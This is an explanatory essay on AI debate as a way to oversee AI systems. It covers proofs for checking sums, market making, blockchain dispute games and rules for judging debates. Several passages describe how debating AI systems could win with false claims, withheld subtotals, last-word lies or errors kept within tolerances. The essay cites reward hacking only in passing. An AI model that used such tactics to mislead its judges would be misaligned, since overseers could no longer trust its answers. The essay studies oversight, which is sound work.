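# Can AI debate verify claims when falsehoods may go unrefuted?

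## What AI debate is and why false claims are expected to be exposed

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a judge who could not have found the right answer alone could still tell which debater had the better case, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

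AI debate is meant to address a problem called scalable oversight. Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, compares training beyond that point to hiring a physicist and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) imagines an AI agent carrying out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Nobody thinks to tell the agent not to compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analyse whichever looks most surprising, and even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output directly.

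A second AI system could point out the flaws. But a person may also be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so the criticism has to be criticized in turn, and so on. In a debate, two AI systems continue this exchange until the judge has enough information to decide.

### The game and its training

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. They decided against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest because, without a prior definition of honesty to test against, the two could agree on a consistent but false story.

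Debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. However, experimenters often assign one side a wrong answer to see whether that side can win. An honest debater defends what it believes is true and attacks only what it believes is false.

The running example in the 2018 paper is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says "Alaska" and Bob says "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them doubts that any further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, the weather in February and the price of flights. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali suggestion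 with "no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali had already defeated Alaska.

The justification for settling a large question by following one line of argument is that strong opponents chose that line. An amateur who cannot assess a professional's moves at Go can still watch two professionals play one game, count the score and form a reasonable view of who is better. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who had worked on the OpenAI experiments, described one debater as having a whole tree of supporting claims in its head while the other walks down the tree looking for a bad leaf. If a capable opponent searches for a bad leaf and the one it reaches is sound, that counts in favour of the whole tree.

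Debate is mainly a training method. Barnes also stressed this, saying that a single debate between untrained systems would give no particular reason to believe the winner. Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which copies of the same model argue both sides over many debates and the training algorithm reinforces whatever wins. AlphaZero learned Go and chess through self-play. To save human time, a second model can learn to imitate the human judge and decide most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

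Ideally, self-play converges to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. In the holiday debate, for example, suppose the judge can rank any two destinations and each debater makes one statement. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so her only good opening is the best destination. Honesty is the best strategy here, even though the judge never has to measure honesty. Irving and colleagues hope the same is true of long debates, based on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

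Training may not reach the equilibrium. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to catch lies because there are none left to catch, so the first to lie again wins.

### Breaking a claim into parts

Most of the theory of debate depends on decomposition, which means supporting a claim with smaller subclaims that together imply it. The 2018 paper illustrates this with counting primes. Take a small case. There are 25 primes below 100, and Alice claims 26. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Her first figure is right, so the second has to be wrong if the total is to come out at 26. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it again, Bob again points to the part with the wrong count, and after seven splits Alice is committed to the claim that 99 is prime. The judge has only had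 to check some additions and one number. (Adding up a long list of numbers works in much the same way.)

Bob only needed to know which half to point to, without showing the judge the correct count or explaining how he knew the upper half was wrong. The number of splits grows very slowly, since doubling the range adds only one split.

### What optimal debaters could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues support their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This judge can answer the questions in the class P on its own.

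The judge can do more with one powerful but untrusted helper. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard example of asking whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. The judge may have no hope of finding such an assignment but can check one quickly, so a helper who says "yes" only has to produce it. NP is the class of questions where a correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check quickly.

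Many questions have no such proof. To show that a move in Go wins, it is not enough to exhibit one good continuation, because the move has to survive every reply. This is where the second debater comes in. If Alice makes one statement x about the question q, Bob makes one reply y, and H is the judge, then Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers still convinces the judge whatever Bob says back. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no restriction on time. It contains exact counting problems like the one about primes, and perfect play in any game of polynomial length.

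*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid debate as one where the honest side can force the correct verdict against any strategy of the other side. It also shows that the judge has to read very little. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate (one elementary step of the computation) in a circuit. The other, Bob, then names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge looks up only that gate. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

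These results all assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The 2018 paper acknowledges this, calls the results only analogies, and notes that its model also assumes a judge who makes no errors. Lechner and colleagues argue that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore require a debate protocol to make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium and to keep it so for debaters with realistic limits. They considered it unclear whether debate could meet the second requirement, although there has been progress since for some classes of problems.

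So we cannot simply apply the theorem to real systems, but we can apply the reasoning that makes it plausible and examine each premise of that reasoning separately.

### The exposure argument

The exposure argument holds that a false claim will in the end come to light, because the opponent can press it down to a step the judge can check. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language account of the proposal, describes the debaters moving to simpler and simpler factual disputes until one is simple enough to judge directly. Spelled out, this takes five premises:

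1. A false claim has a false part.
2. The opponent can find that part.
3. The rules let the opponent press it.
4. The debate lasts long enough to reach a step the judge can check.
5. The judge punishes the debater caught there.

The argument that false claims get caught is an induction on the number of steps left in the debate. When no steps are left, the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to check, and the judge rejects it if it is false. Suppose that false claims get caught whenever N steps remain, and that a debater makes a false claim with N + 1 remaining. Some part of the support for that claim is false. The opponent finds that part and makes it the subject of the debate, which leaves a false claim with N steps remaining, and by assumption that claim gets caught. A debater who lies therefore loses in a debate of any length, and one who understands this has no reason to lie.

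When a debater breaks a false claim into subclaims, either at least one subclaim is false or the subclaims don't imply the claim. Otherwise, the claim would be true. The opponent can attack either fault. This reasoning is simplest when the claim depends on every subclaim. Li and colleagues also consider looser cases, such as a claim that holds if most published papers in a field support it, where one bad paper may not undermine the claim.

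Finding the false part takes computing power. Self-play makes the debaters about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger liar could make claims its opponent cannot refute. But equal strength doesn't help if the error is too well hidden for either debater to find. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with large, slightly flawed arguments, in which an honest debater might be sure there was a mistake but not know where it was.

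Barnes and colleagues call it a key requirement of AI debate that the honest debater can focus on the flawed part of an argument and that the verdict then depends on that part. One successful attack is supposed to be enough, however good the opponent's other points were. In ordinary competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses credit for every point it leaves unanswered.

The length of the debate matters because protocols usually set a depth limit, a maximum number of times the debate may move from a claim to one of its subclaims. Repeatedly halving a range of a million numbers until one is left takes twenty moves, but for an argument about economic policy, it may not be clear beforehand how many moves are needed to reach a checkable step. Irving and colleagues would let a debater say that a question is too deep to settle in the time available, provided it can defend that statement too.

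Finally, the judge has to treat the exposed error as decisive, and people may not. They tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and they may keep trusting a debater who made one moving point and one misleading one. Wrong verdicts can also multiply debaters' mistakes in training. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where debaters can learn from a faultless judge with at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts force them to make on the order of d times k.

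An unrefuted claim is one that no one has shown to be false by the end of the debate, whether or not it is true. The exposure argument would let a judge treat such a claim as probably true, but only if all five premises hold. If one premise fails for a particular claim, perhaps because the opponent can't find the error or the debate ends two steps too early, the claim would go unrefuted whether it was true or false. The judge would then learn nothing from the lack of a refutation. Barnes similarly told Filan that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only on the assumption that the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms.

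In practice, a judge will know only that the premises hold fairly often, not whether they hold in a particular debate. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. A false claim is then refuted in about 59% of debates and goes unrefuted in the other 41%. If half of all claims are true and no true claim is ever refuted, an unrefuted claim has about a 71% chance of being true. That is higher than the 50% chance before the debate, but too low to count as verification.

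In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that under some natural judging rules the induction never starts. If the judge just favours whichever answer seems more likely to be right, a debater may have no reason to break its claim into parts, since each part gives the opponent one more thing to attack.

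## How debate can check the sum of a long list

The induction does work for adding up a list of numbers, provided the rules force the debaters to break up their claims. In a 2020 example from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, a judge wants to know the sum of N numbers but can add only two at a time, and each argument may cite only two numbers and state their sum. Shah pointed out that a debate can settle the question with a transcript whose length grows only with the logarithm of N, as in the debate about counting primes.

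### A worked example

Suppose the list is 7, 12, 5, 9, 14, 3, 8, 6, which adds up to 64. Alice claims 65. Bob has added up the list himself and objects, so Alice has to give the sum of each half. She says the first four numbers add up to 33 and the last four add up to 32. The judge adds 33 and 32 and gets 65, so Alice's figures are at least consistent.

Bob knows that the last four numbers add up to 31, so he challenges Alice's figure of 32. Alice splits it into 17 (for 14 and 3) and 15 (for 8 and 6), and the judge confirms that 17 and 15 make 32. Bob then challenges the 15. The judge adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and Alice loses. The judge has done three additions and looked at two numbers on the list.

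Alice could have put the error somewhere else. Her total of 65 could also be split into 34 and 31, or into 43 and 22, where both figures are wrong. But she can't give the correct figure for both halves, because 33 and 31 make 64 and the judge would see that this doesn't match her total.

### Why a false sum always gets caught

Call the stated sum minus the true sum the error, e. Alice's 65 has an error of 1. If her two half-sums add up to her total, then their errors add up to the error in the total:

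e = e₁ + e₂.

When e isn't zero, e₁ and e₂ can't both be zero. So if the claimed sum is false, at least one of the claimed half-sums is also false, unless the half-sums visibly fail to add up to the claimed sum.

The rest of the argument uses the same induction as the exposure argument, but also counts the judge's additions. Checking the sum of two numbers takes one addition. Now suppose that a false sum of 2ᵏ numbers is always caught within k additions, and that Alice states a false sum for a list twice as long. The judge adds her sums for the two halves. If the result differs from her total, she is caught. Otherwise at least one half-sum is false, and Bob challenges it. That false half-sum is caught within k more additions, so the whole check takes at most k + 1.

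A false sum of N numbers therefore gets caught within log₂ N additions, rounded up. For a million numbers that is 20.

If Alice is honest, she can win under the same rules. Suppose she truthfully claims 64 and supports it with 33 and 31. Both figures are true, so whichever one Bob attacks, she can support it with two more true figures. This continues until the judge adds two numbers from the list and finds that she was right. So if both debaters play well, Alice wins exactly when her sum is true.

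Catching Alice in a false step proves that her argument is bad, but her total could still be right. If she had claimed the correct total of 64 but split it into 34 and 30, Bob could have attacked the 30 and won. Alice would never argue this way if she added correctly, which is why the proof is about good play and not about every possible debate. Refuting 65 also doesn't establish 64, because someone still has to claim 64 and defend it under the same rules.

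### The rules that the proof relies on

Each time Bob attacks a sum of more than two numbers, Alice must split it into two smaller sums. If she could simply repeat that the last four numbers add up to 32, the judge would have nothing to check and would need another rule for dealing with her refusal to split the sum.

Her subclaims must also cover strictly fewer numbers than the claim they support. Otherwise she could argue in a circle, supporting her total of 65 by saying that the list adds up to 65 when read backwards, and supporting that by pointing to the original order. This rule guarantees only that the debate eventually ends. If Alice may split off one number at a time, she can say that the first number is 7 and the other seven add up to 58. Bob attacks the 58, Alice splits off the 12, and so on. With a million numbers, the judge might have to do 999,999 additions, and a debate with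 a depth limit of 20 can end before Bob exposes her error. The figure of 20 additions depends on cutting the list roughly in half each time.

Bob has to be able to add, but N − 1 additions give him every half-sum he could need, as long as he keeps the intermediate results. Suppose instead that he can't add and picks a half at random each time, while Alice always confines her error to one half. On the list of eight, he chooses twice, so he reaches the false pair with probability 1/4. On a list of 2²⁰ numbers, about a million, he chooses 19 times, and his chance falls to about one in 524,000. The judge would then accept nearly every false sum. In the debate above, the judge never checked Alice's 33 and accepted it only because Bob didn't dispute it, so the judge was relying on Bob's arithmetic. On harder questions, the honest debater may need far more computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and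 Piliouras try to solve this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

Finally, the proof requires the judge to decide the debate on the last addition alone. Alice was right about the 33 and the 17, and her total was off by only 1. A judge who scored the debaters on their overall record, or who thought 65 was close enough, might prefer her even after finding that 8 and 6 make 14.

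### Checking the sum with only one adviser

Without Bob, the judge has only one adviser, who may be lying. If the adviser says that the first four numbers add up to 33, the judge can't rely on it, because the judge can't add four numbers and knows that nobody will object if the figure is wrong. So the adviser has to show every addition: 7 and 12 make 19, 19 and 5 make 24, and so on to the end of the list.

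| Numbers in the list | Judge's additions in a debate, at most | Judge's additions with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 999,999 |

This is a small version of the difference between NP and PSPACE, because the single adviser's proof is as long as the list.

Shah came up with the list to criticize market making, an alternative to debate that another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger, proposed in *AI safety via market making*. Developers would train two models, a market maker and a trader. The market maker predicts the judge's final answer, and the trader makes whatever argument will shift that prediction the most. The market maker then predicts again, and they repeat this until the prediction stops changing. After training, developers would keep the market maker and discard the trader.

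The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if a statement turns out to be true. Suppose a share that pays $1 costs 40 cents, and a trader knows an argument that will raise everyone's estimate of the statement's probability to 60%. The trader can buy shares, then present the argument, and gain 20 cents a share. If the price is stable, nobody has such an argument left. Hubinger hoped that a stable prediction would similarly show what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

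Shah objected that a judge in this scheme is in the same position as a judge with one adviser. The judge has no reason to trust a trader's claim about half the list, so the transcript has to grow in proportion to N.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger answered that market making could settle the sum in a single step if the trader may cite the market maker's predictions. The judge would listen to only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the trader may point out that the sum is that number. For a longer list, the trader may say what the market maker predicts for the sum of each half and add the two predictions.

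The proof is again by induction. The market maker must be right about single numbers, because otherwise the trader could correct it and profit. Now suppose it is right about all lists shorter than N, and take the list of eight as an example. If it predicts 65 for the whole list, the trader can point out that it also predicts 33 and 31 for the halves, which add up to 64. The trader has nothing to gain only if the market maker predicts 64 for the whole list. The judge never has to check any list shorter than the halves, so the number of steps doesn't depend on the length of the list.

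Shah replied that the judge would now be trusting the market maker on questions the judge can't check. Early in training, many of the market maker's predictions will be wrong. The trader can cite a wrong half-sum, the judge will treat it as correct, and training will push the market maker towards a wrong total. To fix this, Hubinger suggested working through the subquestions some of the time during training. Shah accepted that the scheme works for the list, where every sum depends on smaller sums and the smallest can be trained first, but he doubted that most questions have such an obvious order from simple to hard.

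His other worry was that judges will listen to more than two kinds of argument. Suppose the trader claims to have picked 2 of 100 numbers at random, got 20 and 30, and estimated the total at 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. If the claim moves the judge at all, the trader gains by making it. Hubinger thought a further argument could usually reverse the effect on the judge, so the trader would eventually have no reason to mislead. Shah said this works only if all the necessary arguments fit into the transcript.

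He gave a case where they don't. The judge wants to know how many of N coins came up heads and can look at one coin at a time. A sensible guess is the number of heads seen so far plus half the number of unseen coins. Each new coin moves the guess up or down by half a head. If there are far more coins than steps, the trader can keep earning by revealing one random coin after another. The trader would earn nothing if the market maker knew the true count from the start. Shah conceded that some way of judging would solve this case too, but thought it unreasonable to expect people to find one for every question.

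I think the two were partly talking about different kinds of work. Hubinger's single step works only after training has made the market maker right about all the shorter lists, whereas in a debate Bob can attack a wrong half-sum immediately. Hubinger was fairly clear about the difference in a follow-up post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He proved there that a version of market making can in theory handle every question that some computer program can answer in finite time. The proof assumes the judge knows that the model is optimal, which he noted isn't the same as the judge being able to verify the answer. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) tried market making with language models as the traders, which update a shared probability as they present evidence and reasoning.

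### The same search on whole computations

Computer scientists have been using this kind of search to check computations since well before AI debate. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client with a weak computer who pays several powerful servers to run the same program. The client gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length of the computation. They built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and found it practical on live cloud services. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name and added a one-round protocol for a narrower class of computations.

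If two servers start from the same state and report different results, there must be a first step where they differ, and a referee can find it. Suppose both servers add the numbers in the list one by one. The honest server's running totals are 7, 19, 24, 33, 47, 50, 58 and 64. The other server's totals are the same up to 50, followed by 59 and 65. The referee asks for the total after four numbers, and both report 33. After six numbers, both report 50. After seven, the honest server reports 58 and the other 59. The referee adds the seventh number, 8, to 50 and gets 58.

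Lying about its running totals doesn't help the dishonest server. Whatever total it gives at the midpoint, the servers will agree at the start of one half of the range and disagree at its end, and the search continues in that half. The honest server's totals are all correct, so any total the servers agree on is also correct. When the range has shrunk to one step, the referee runs that step from a correct total and gets the honest server's result.

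The referee's job here is easier than the judge's in Alice and Bob's debate, because both servers claim to have a complete record of the computation. The referee can see where the records differ, so nobody has to work out which half is wrong.

For a real program, the state includes everything in the computer's memory, which is too much to send at every step. The servers instead send a hash, a short fingerprint of the state. The hash function must make it infeasible to find two different states with the same hash, so that a server can't send a hash and later pretend its state was something else.

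### Dispute games on blockchains

Blockchains such as Ethereum are public records that many computers maintain at once, so running programs on them is expensive. Services called rollups process transactions elsewhere and post only the results to the blockchain. An optimistic rollup treats a result as valid unless someone challenges it within a set period, and a challenge starts a dispute game.

*Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (2022) describes how Optimism, one of these services, handles a challenge. Both parties post a hash of the memory halfway through the disputed computation. If the hashes match, they move on to the middle of the second half, and otherwise to the middle of the first. They repeat this until they find the first instruction they disagree about. The blockchain then runs only that instruction, using an interpreter of about 400 lines. Both parties have to keep decomposing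 the computation, because if either stops responding, the other wins when the dispute period ends.

The search is about as short as the theory predicts. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the example of a program with around 2²¹ (about two million) instructions, where each player makes 21 moves. A game may still take up to two weeks, because the Ethereum community generally allows each player one week.

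According to *Specular* (2022), a false result can't be confirmed as long as at least one honest party follows the protocol. But if nobody reruns the computation, a false result goes unchallenged and looks exactly like a true one. Rollups put money at stake to encourage people to check results and to be honest about them. They fine those who post false results and also those who challenge valid ones, which *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) explains as a defence against floods of false claims. In the model in *Hollow Victory* (2025), participants must put down a deposit to take part, and both sides add another when a dispute begins.

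### When honest machines disagree

The same search can settle disputes about machine learning computations. *opML* (2024) repeatedly halves the disputed computation until one step is left, which a program on the blockchain checks. Training a large model is harder to check this way because its state can take up many gigabytes.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the search into two phases. The referee first finds the training step at which two companies' records diverge, then the first operator within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication, where their outputs differ. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. To find the training step, the companies save checkpoints at intervals and rerun only the disputed stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they rerun less than 6%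 of the training. *Verde* drops strict halving because, with fewer than 100 hashes, it's quicker to send them all at once.

Their guarantee, like the one from 2011, requires at least one company to be honest. The referee then accepts the honest company's result. If every company is dishonest, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining company's wrong result.

Two honest companies can also get different results, because computers round after every operation and the order of additions therefore matters. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends up with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different graphics chips split up the work differently, so they add in different orders. An honest company would then lose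 a dispute game that requires identical results.

Arun and colleagues solve this by fixing the order of operations on every machine. With the order fixed, training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on a high-end chip (an A100) and 374% longer on a smaller one (a T4). They still estimate that the whole scheme takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, while cryptographic proofs of correctness take at least 10,000 times as much. Their software only works when each company uses a single chip, but companies usually train large models on many.

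Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, allow small differences instead. Each operator has a tolerance, and a challenger attacks the first part of the computation whose output falls outside it. For the final check, the referee can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause, which takes little computation but sets a lenient limit. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, a committee compares the result with the differences that occur between chips, which were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than that limit in the paper's tests on language models. The committee needs an honest majority, so one honest party is no longer enough.

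Tolerances also undermine the proof itself. If the judge accepts any sum of two numbers that is off by no more than 0.3, Alice can claim that the four pairs in the list make 19.25, 14.25, 17.25 and 14.25. Each figure is only 0.25 too high, and together they make exactly 65. Her total is false, but every step is within the tolerance, so Bob can't find one that the judge would reject.

To test whether someone could exploit this, Yao and colleagues designed attacks that add small errors after each operator to change the model's final output. With only the lenient check, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. None succeeded on any of the four models tested when the stricter thresholds were used, and the permitted errors didn't tend to build up. This is good evidence about rounding in neural networks, but it is much less reassuring about arguments in words, where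 a judge might accept ten slightly exaggerated steps and end up far from the truth.

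## What a judge should infer from an unrefuted claim

The proof for sums works because the rules force Alice to split her total. The 2018 proposal has no such rule; it gives the judge a one-line instruction and lets the debaters say whatever they like. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Demski asked how the judge would have to pick winners for debaters to split a long sum without being forced to. The judging rule had to make honesty the best strategy at equilibrium, but it also had to steer debaters who were still bad at arguing. People also had to be able to follow it, whether the debaters were very bad or excellent.

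### Believing the likelier side

The natural rule is for the judge to weigh everything the debaters said and choose the answer that seems more likely to be true. Demski called this "honest judging" and thought it would be ideal if it worked.

Early in training, an honest judge gives the debaters no reason to split the sum. In the earlier example of eight numbers, where Alice claims the total is 65 and Bob claims 64, suppose that neither has learned to add yet. The judge knows this, so he learns nothing when Alice says the halves come to 33 and 32, or when Bob objects that the 32 should be 31. Even if they get down to the last pair and the judge finds that 8 and 6 don't make 15, he still doesn't know the total. Correcting that mistake gives 64 only if Alice's 33 and 17 are right, and he has just seen that she can't add 8 and 6. So he doesn't side with Bob merely because Bob caught her mistake.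 Since the debaters get no reward for giving subtotals or objecting to them, training doesn't reinforce either.

Late in training, the judge may trust the debaters too much. Suppose Alice, who answers first, has been right in 95% of past debates. An honest judge should then side with Bob only if his evidence is more than 19 times as likely to appear when Alice is wrong as when she is right. His objections alone aren't enough, since he has to object to something whether or not she is right. Catching Alice in a false statement may not be enough either, because her mistake might not affect her answer. As her record improves, she therefore has less reason to be careful.

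Honesty therefore isn't secure at equilibrium with either kind of judge. A distrustful judge can't decide the total from many unverified subtotals and a few pairs that add up. A trusting judge accepts any total Alice names. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he wanted to see an argument for that.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended honest judging. She suggested making up for the scarce early feedback with other data, for example by first training the debaters on debates between people. However, she had in mind questions where a person can follow the whole argument once an AI has found it. Debate would still be useful there, because the AI finds the argument much faster than a person would. The sum of a million numbers isn't such a question, since nobody could follow every addition.

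### Accepting whatever nobody refutes

Demski also considered a rule like the one in high-school debating. The judge counts a statement as right if nobody opposes it and wrong if somebody refutes it, unless someone refutes the refutation. Under this rule, Alice's 33 and 32 count in her favour until Bob answers them, so she has a reason to give them.

But she has the same reason to give false ones. Before the debaters have learned to find errors, the rule rewards whoever makes more claims than the other can answer. Once they have learned, it rewards whoever speaks last, because Bob can end the debate by falsely saying that the first four numbers make 32, and Alice has no turn left to correct him. At equilibrium, the winner would depend on the order of turns and hardly at all on the list. Demski called this a terrible rule and didn't examine it in detail.

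In the proof for sums, the judge also accepts undisputed figures, but nobody can win with a final statement that the judge cannot check.

### Punishing the first falsehood

Demski at first preferred a rule under which the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. The rule comes from the holiday debate, where Alice loses as soon as she abandons Alaska. The opponent may help the judge see that a statement is false, but only with arguments the judge can accept on their own merits. If nobody says anything false, the judge picks the more likely answer. Demski hoped that debaters would learn to stay honest for longer and longer. He changed his mind because, under this rule, the judge gives a statement no credit for going unrefuted.

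He imagined a debate in which the first AI says that a list adds up to 92 and offers no support. The second AI says the total is 91, with 50 from the first half and 41 from the second. The first AI calls this a lie but won't say which figure is wrong. When its opponent protests that the game is broken unless both of them split up their sums, it replies that the rules don't require it to. The debate is too short to add up the whole list, and the judge trusts the first AI more, so the first AI wins.

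The first AI has an incentive to state only the total. Subtotals can't help it, because the judge gives no credit for unverified figures and can't verify a sum of more than two numbers. Each subtotal also gives the opponent another figure to attack. An honest debater that gets 1% of its additions wrong and shows the judge 20 of them has an 18% chance of losing because of a mistake, a risk it avoids by stating only the total.

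Checking a pair of numbers doesn't help much either. If the judge confirms that 8 and 6 make 14, six of the eight numbers are still missing from the sum, so the judge has no better idea whether the total is 64 or 65.

Early in training, this rule does some good because debaters learn to avoid errors that the judge can spot. But they can avoid them just as well by saying less. Late in training, the debaters say nothing the judge can catch, so the judge picks the likelier side, which is usually whoever answered first. At equilibrium, the debaters state bare totals, and the rule does nothing to keep those totals true.

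A judge can sometimes do better by announcing a rule that the wrong side will find harder to satisfy. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases tend to go with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides. Each submits four historical examples and loses at once if any of them is false. But each side can find four true examples, so the politician learns nothing from the examples alone.

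Suppose that 32 past increases support one side and 8 the other. The politician could announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four examples and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets, while the other economist can choose from only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. Although the ranking has nothing to do with wages, it works because the side with more evidence has more sets to choose from. In Demski's debate, by contrast, the first AI can say "92" just as easily whether or not it's true.

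### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the 2018 proposal, replied to Demski that the judge's inference should depend on how much of the debate is left:

- With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- With N + 1 rounds left and no challenge, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every one of its statements in a debate of N rounds, and answers on that basis.

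If a debater challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement with one fewer round. Under the rules OpenAI used at the end of 2019, whoever wins the argument over that statement wins the whole debate, and the judge ignores the original disagreement. Christiano said that under newer rules the debate would return to the original claim afterwards, so that a debater who had made an untenable claim would also be penalized for it.

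The first AI can no longer win by refusing to give subtotals. Its opponent has said the halves add up to 50 and 41. If the first AI doesn't challenge either figure, the judge assumes the opponent could have defended both, adds them up and gets 91. If it challenges the 50, the opponent can defend that figure as in the proof for sums. Christiano argued more generally that a debater who justifies its answer will beat one who neither justifies its own answer nor challenges the other's.

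The same rule also penalizes false justifications, but only after some training. At first a debater may get away with splitting 92 into 51 and 41, because its opponent hasn't learned to challenge the 51. But the opponent can learn from losing debates it could have won. Li and colleagues rely less on the judge's instructions, because their protocol requires Alice to break up her claims and makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

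Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption is false at the beginning of training, when the opponent may fail to challenge a claim only because it can't add numbers. The judge is supposed to score the debate as if the assumption were true, whether or not the judge believes it. He expected the judge's scores and beliefs to agree eventually, because if debate works, the better answer keeps winning, and a judge who knows this will believe the winner. But he described this agreement as a consequence of debate working, not as part of the argument that it works.

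Barnes and colleagues had turned this into instructions for human judges. A debater could concede or challenge an objection. If rounds remained and the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was to assume that each objection would probably have held up and that the other claims had no obvious flaws. Judges were also to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so they could treat anything both sides agreed on as true and decide against a debater on clear evidence of a single lie.

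This second assumption is often false too, especially early in training, when both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argued that this doesn't affect optimal play, because honesty is the best strategy if the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, however the judge handles a debate between two liars. They hadn't settled how it would affect the training of real models.

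A more recent paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), puts the burden of proof directly on the debater in one of its judge prompts. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the training signal. Under this prompt, the judge reads only Alice's solution to a mathematics problem and decides whether her original answer is correct. This is close to honest judging, except that her solution counts as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without a complete proof, so she can't win just by citing a theorem unfamiliar to the judge.

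### How much an unchallenged claim shows

Under Christiano's rule, an unchallenged claim is only as good as the debate it could have survived. In terms of probability,

odds that the claim is true, after no challenge = odds before × P(no challenge | true) / P(no challenge | false).

If false claims go unchallenged as often as true ones, the fraction is 1 and the judge learns nothing.

For the list of eight numbers, the fraction changes abruptly with N. Suppose both debaters can add, and count each move from a sum to one of its halves as a round. With two rounds, Bob can get from Alice's total of 65 to her 32 for four of the numbers, and then to her 15 for two of them, which the judge can check. With one round, the debate ends at the sum of four numbers, and the judge has to guess, because Alice's false 32 looks as good as Bob's true 31. So the judge can't infer anything about whether Alice's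 total is true from the fact that it could survive one round, but can conclude that it's true if it could survive two. For 2²⁰ numbers, the change comes at N = 19.

For most questions, the judge won't know how many rounds it takes to reach something checkable. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the claim had a 50% chance of being true before the debate, and the opponent challenges every false claim that it could expose in time. If the debate lasts N = 3 rounds, an unchallenged claim has about a 59% chance of being true. If N = 8, the chance is about 83%. These figures would be lower if the opponent missed some errors.

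Christiano gave similar advice about short debates in his exchange with Demski. If a debater says X is true because of Y and Z, and no rounds are left, the judge shouldn't accept X unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise, the better answer would be "I don't know but I suspect X". He thought skilled debaters would therefore choose justifications simple enough to defend in the rounds they had. If conflicting statements were equally defensible, the judge would mostly ignore them.

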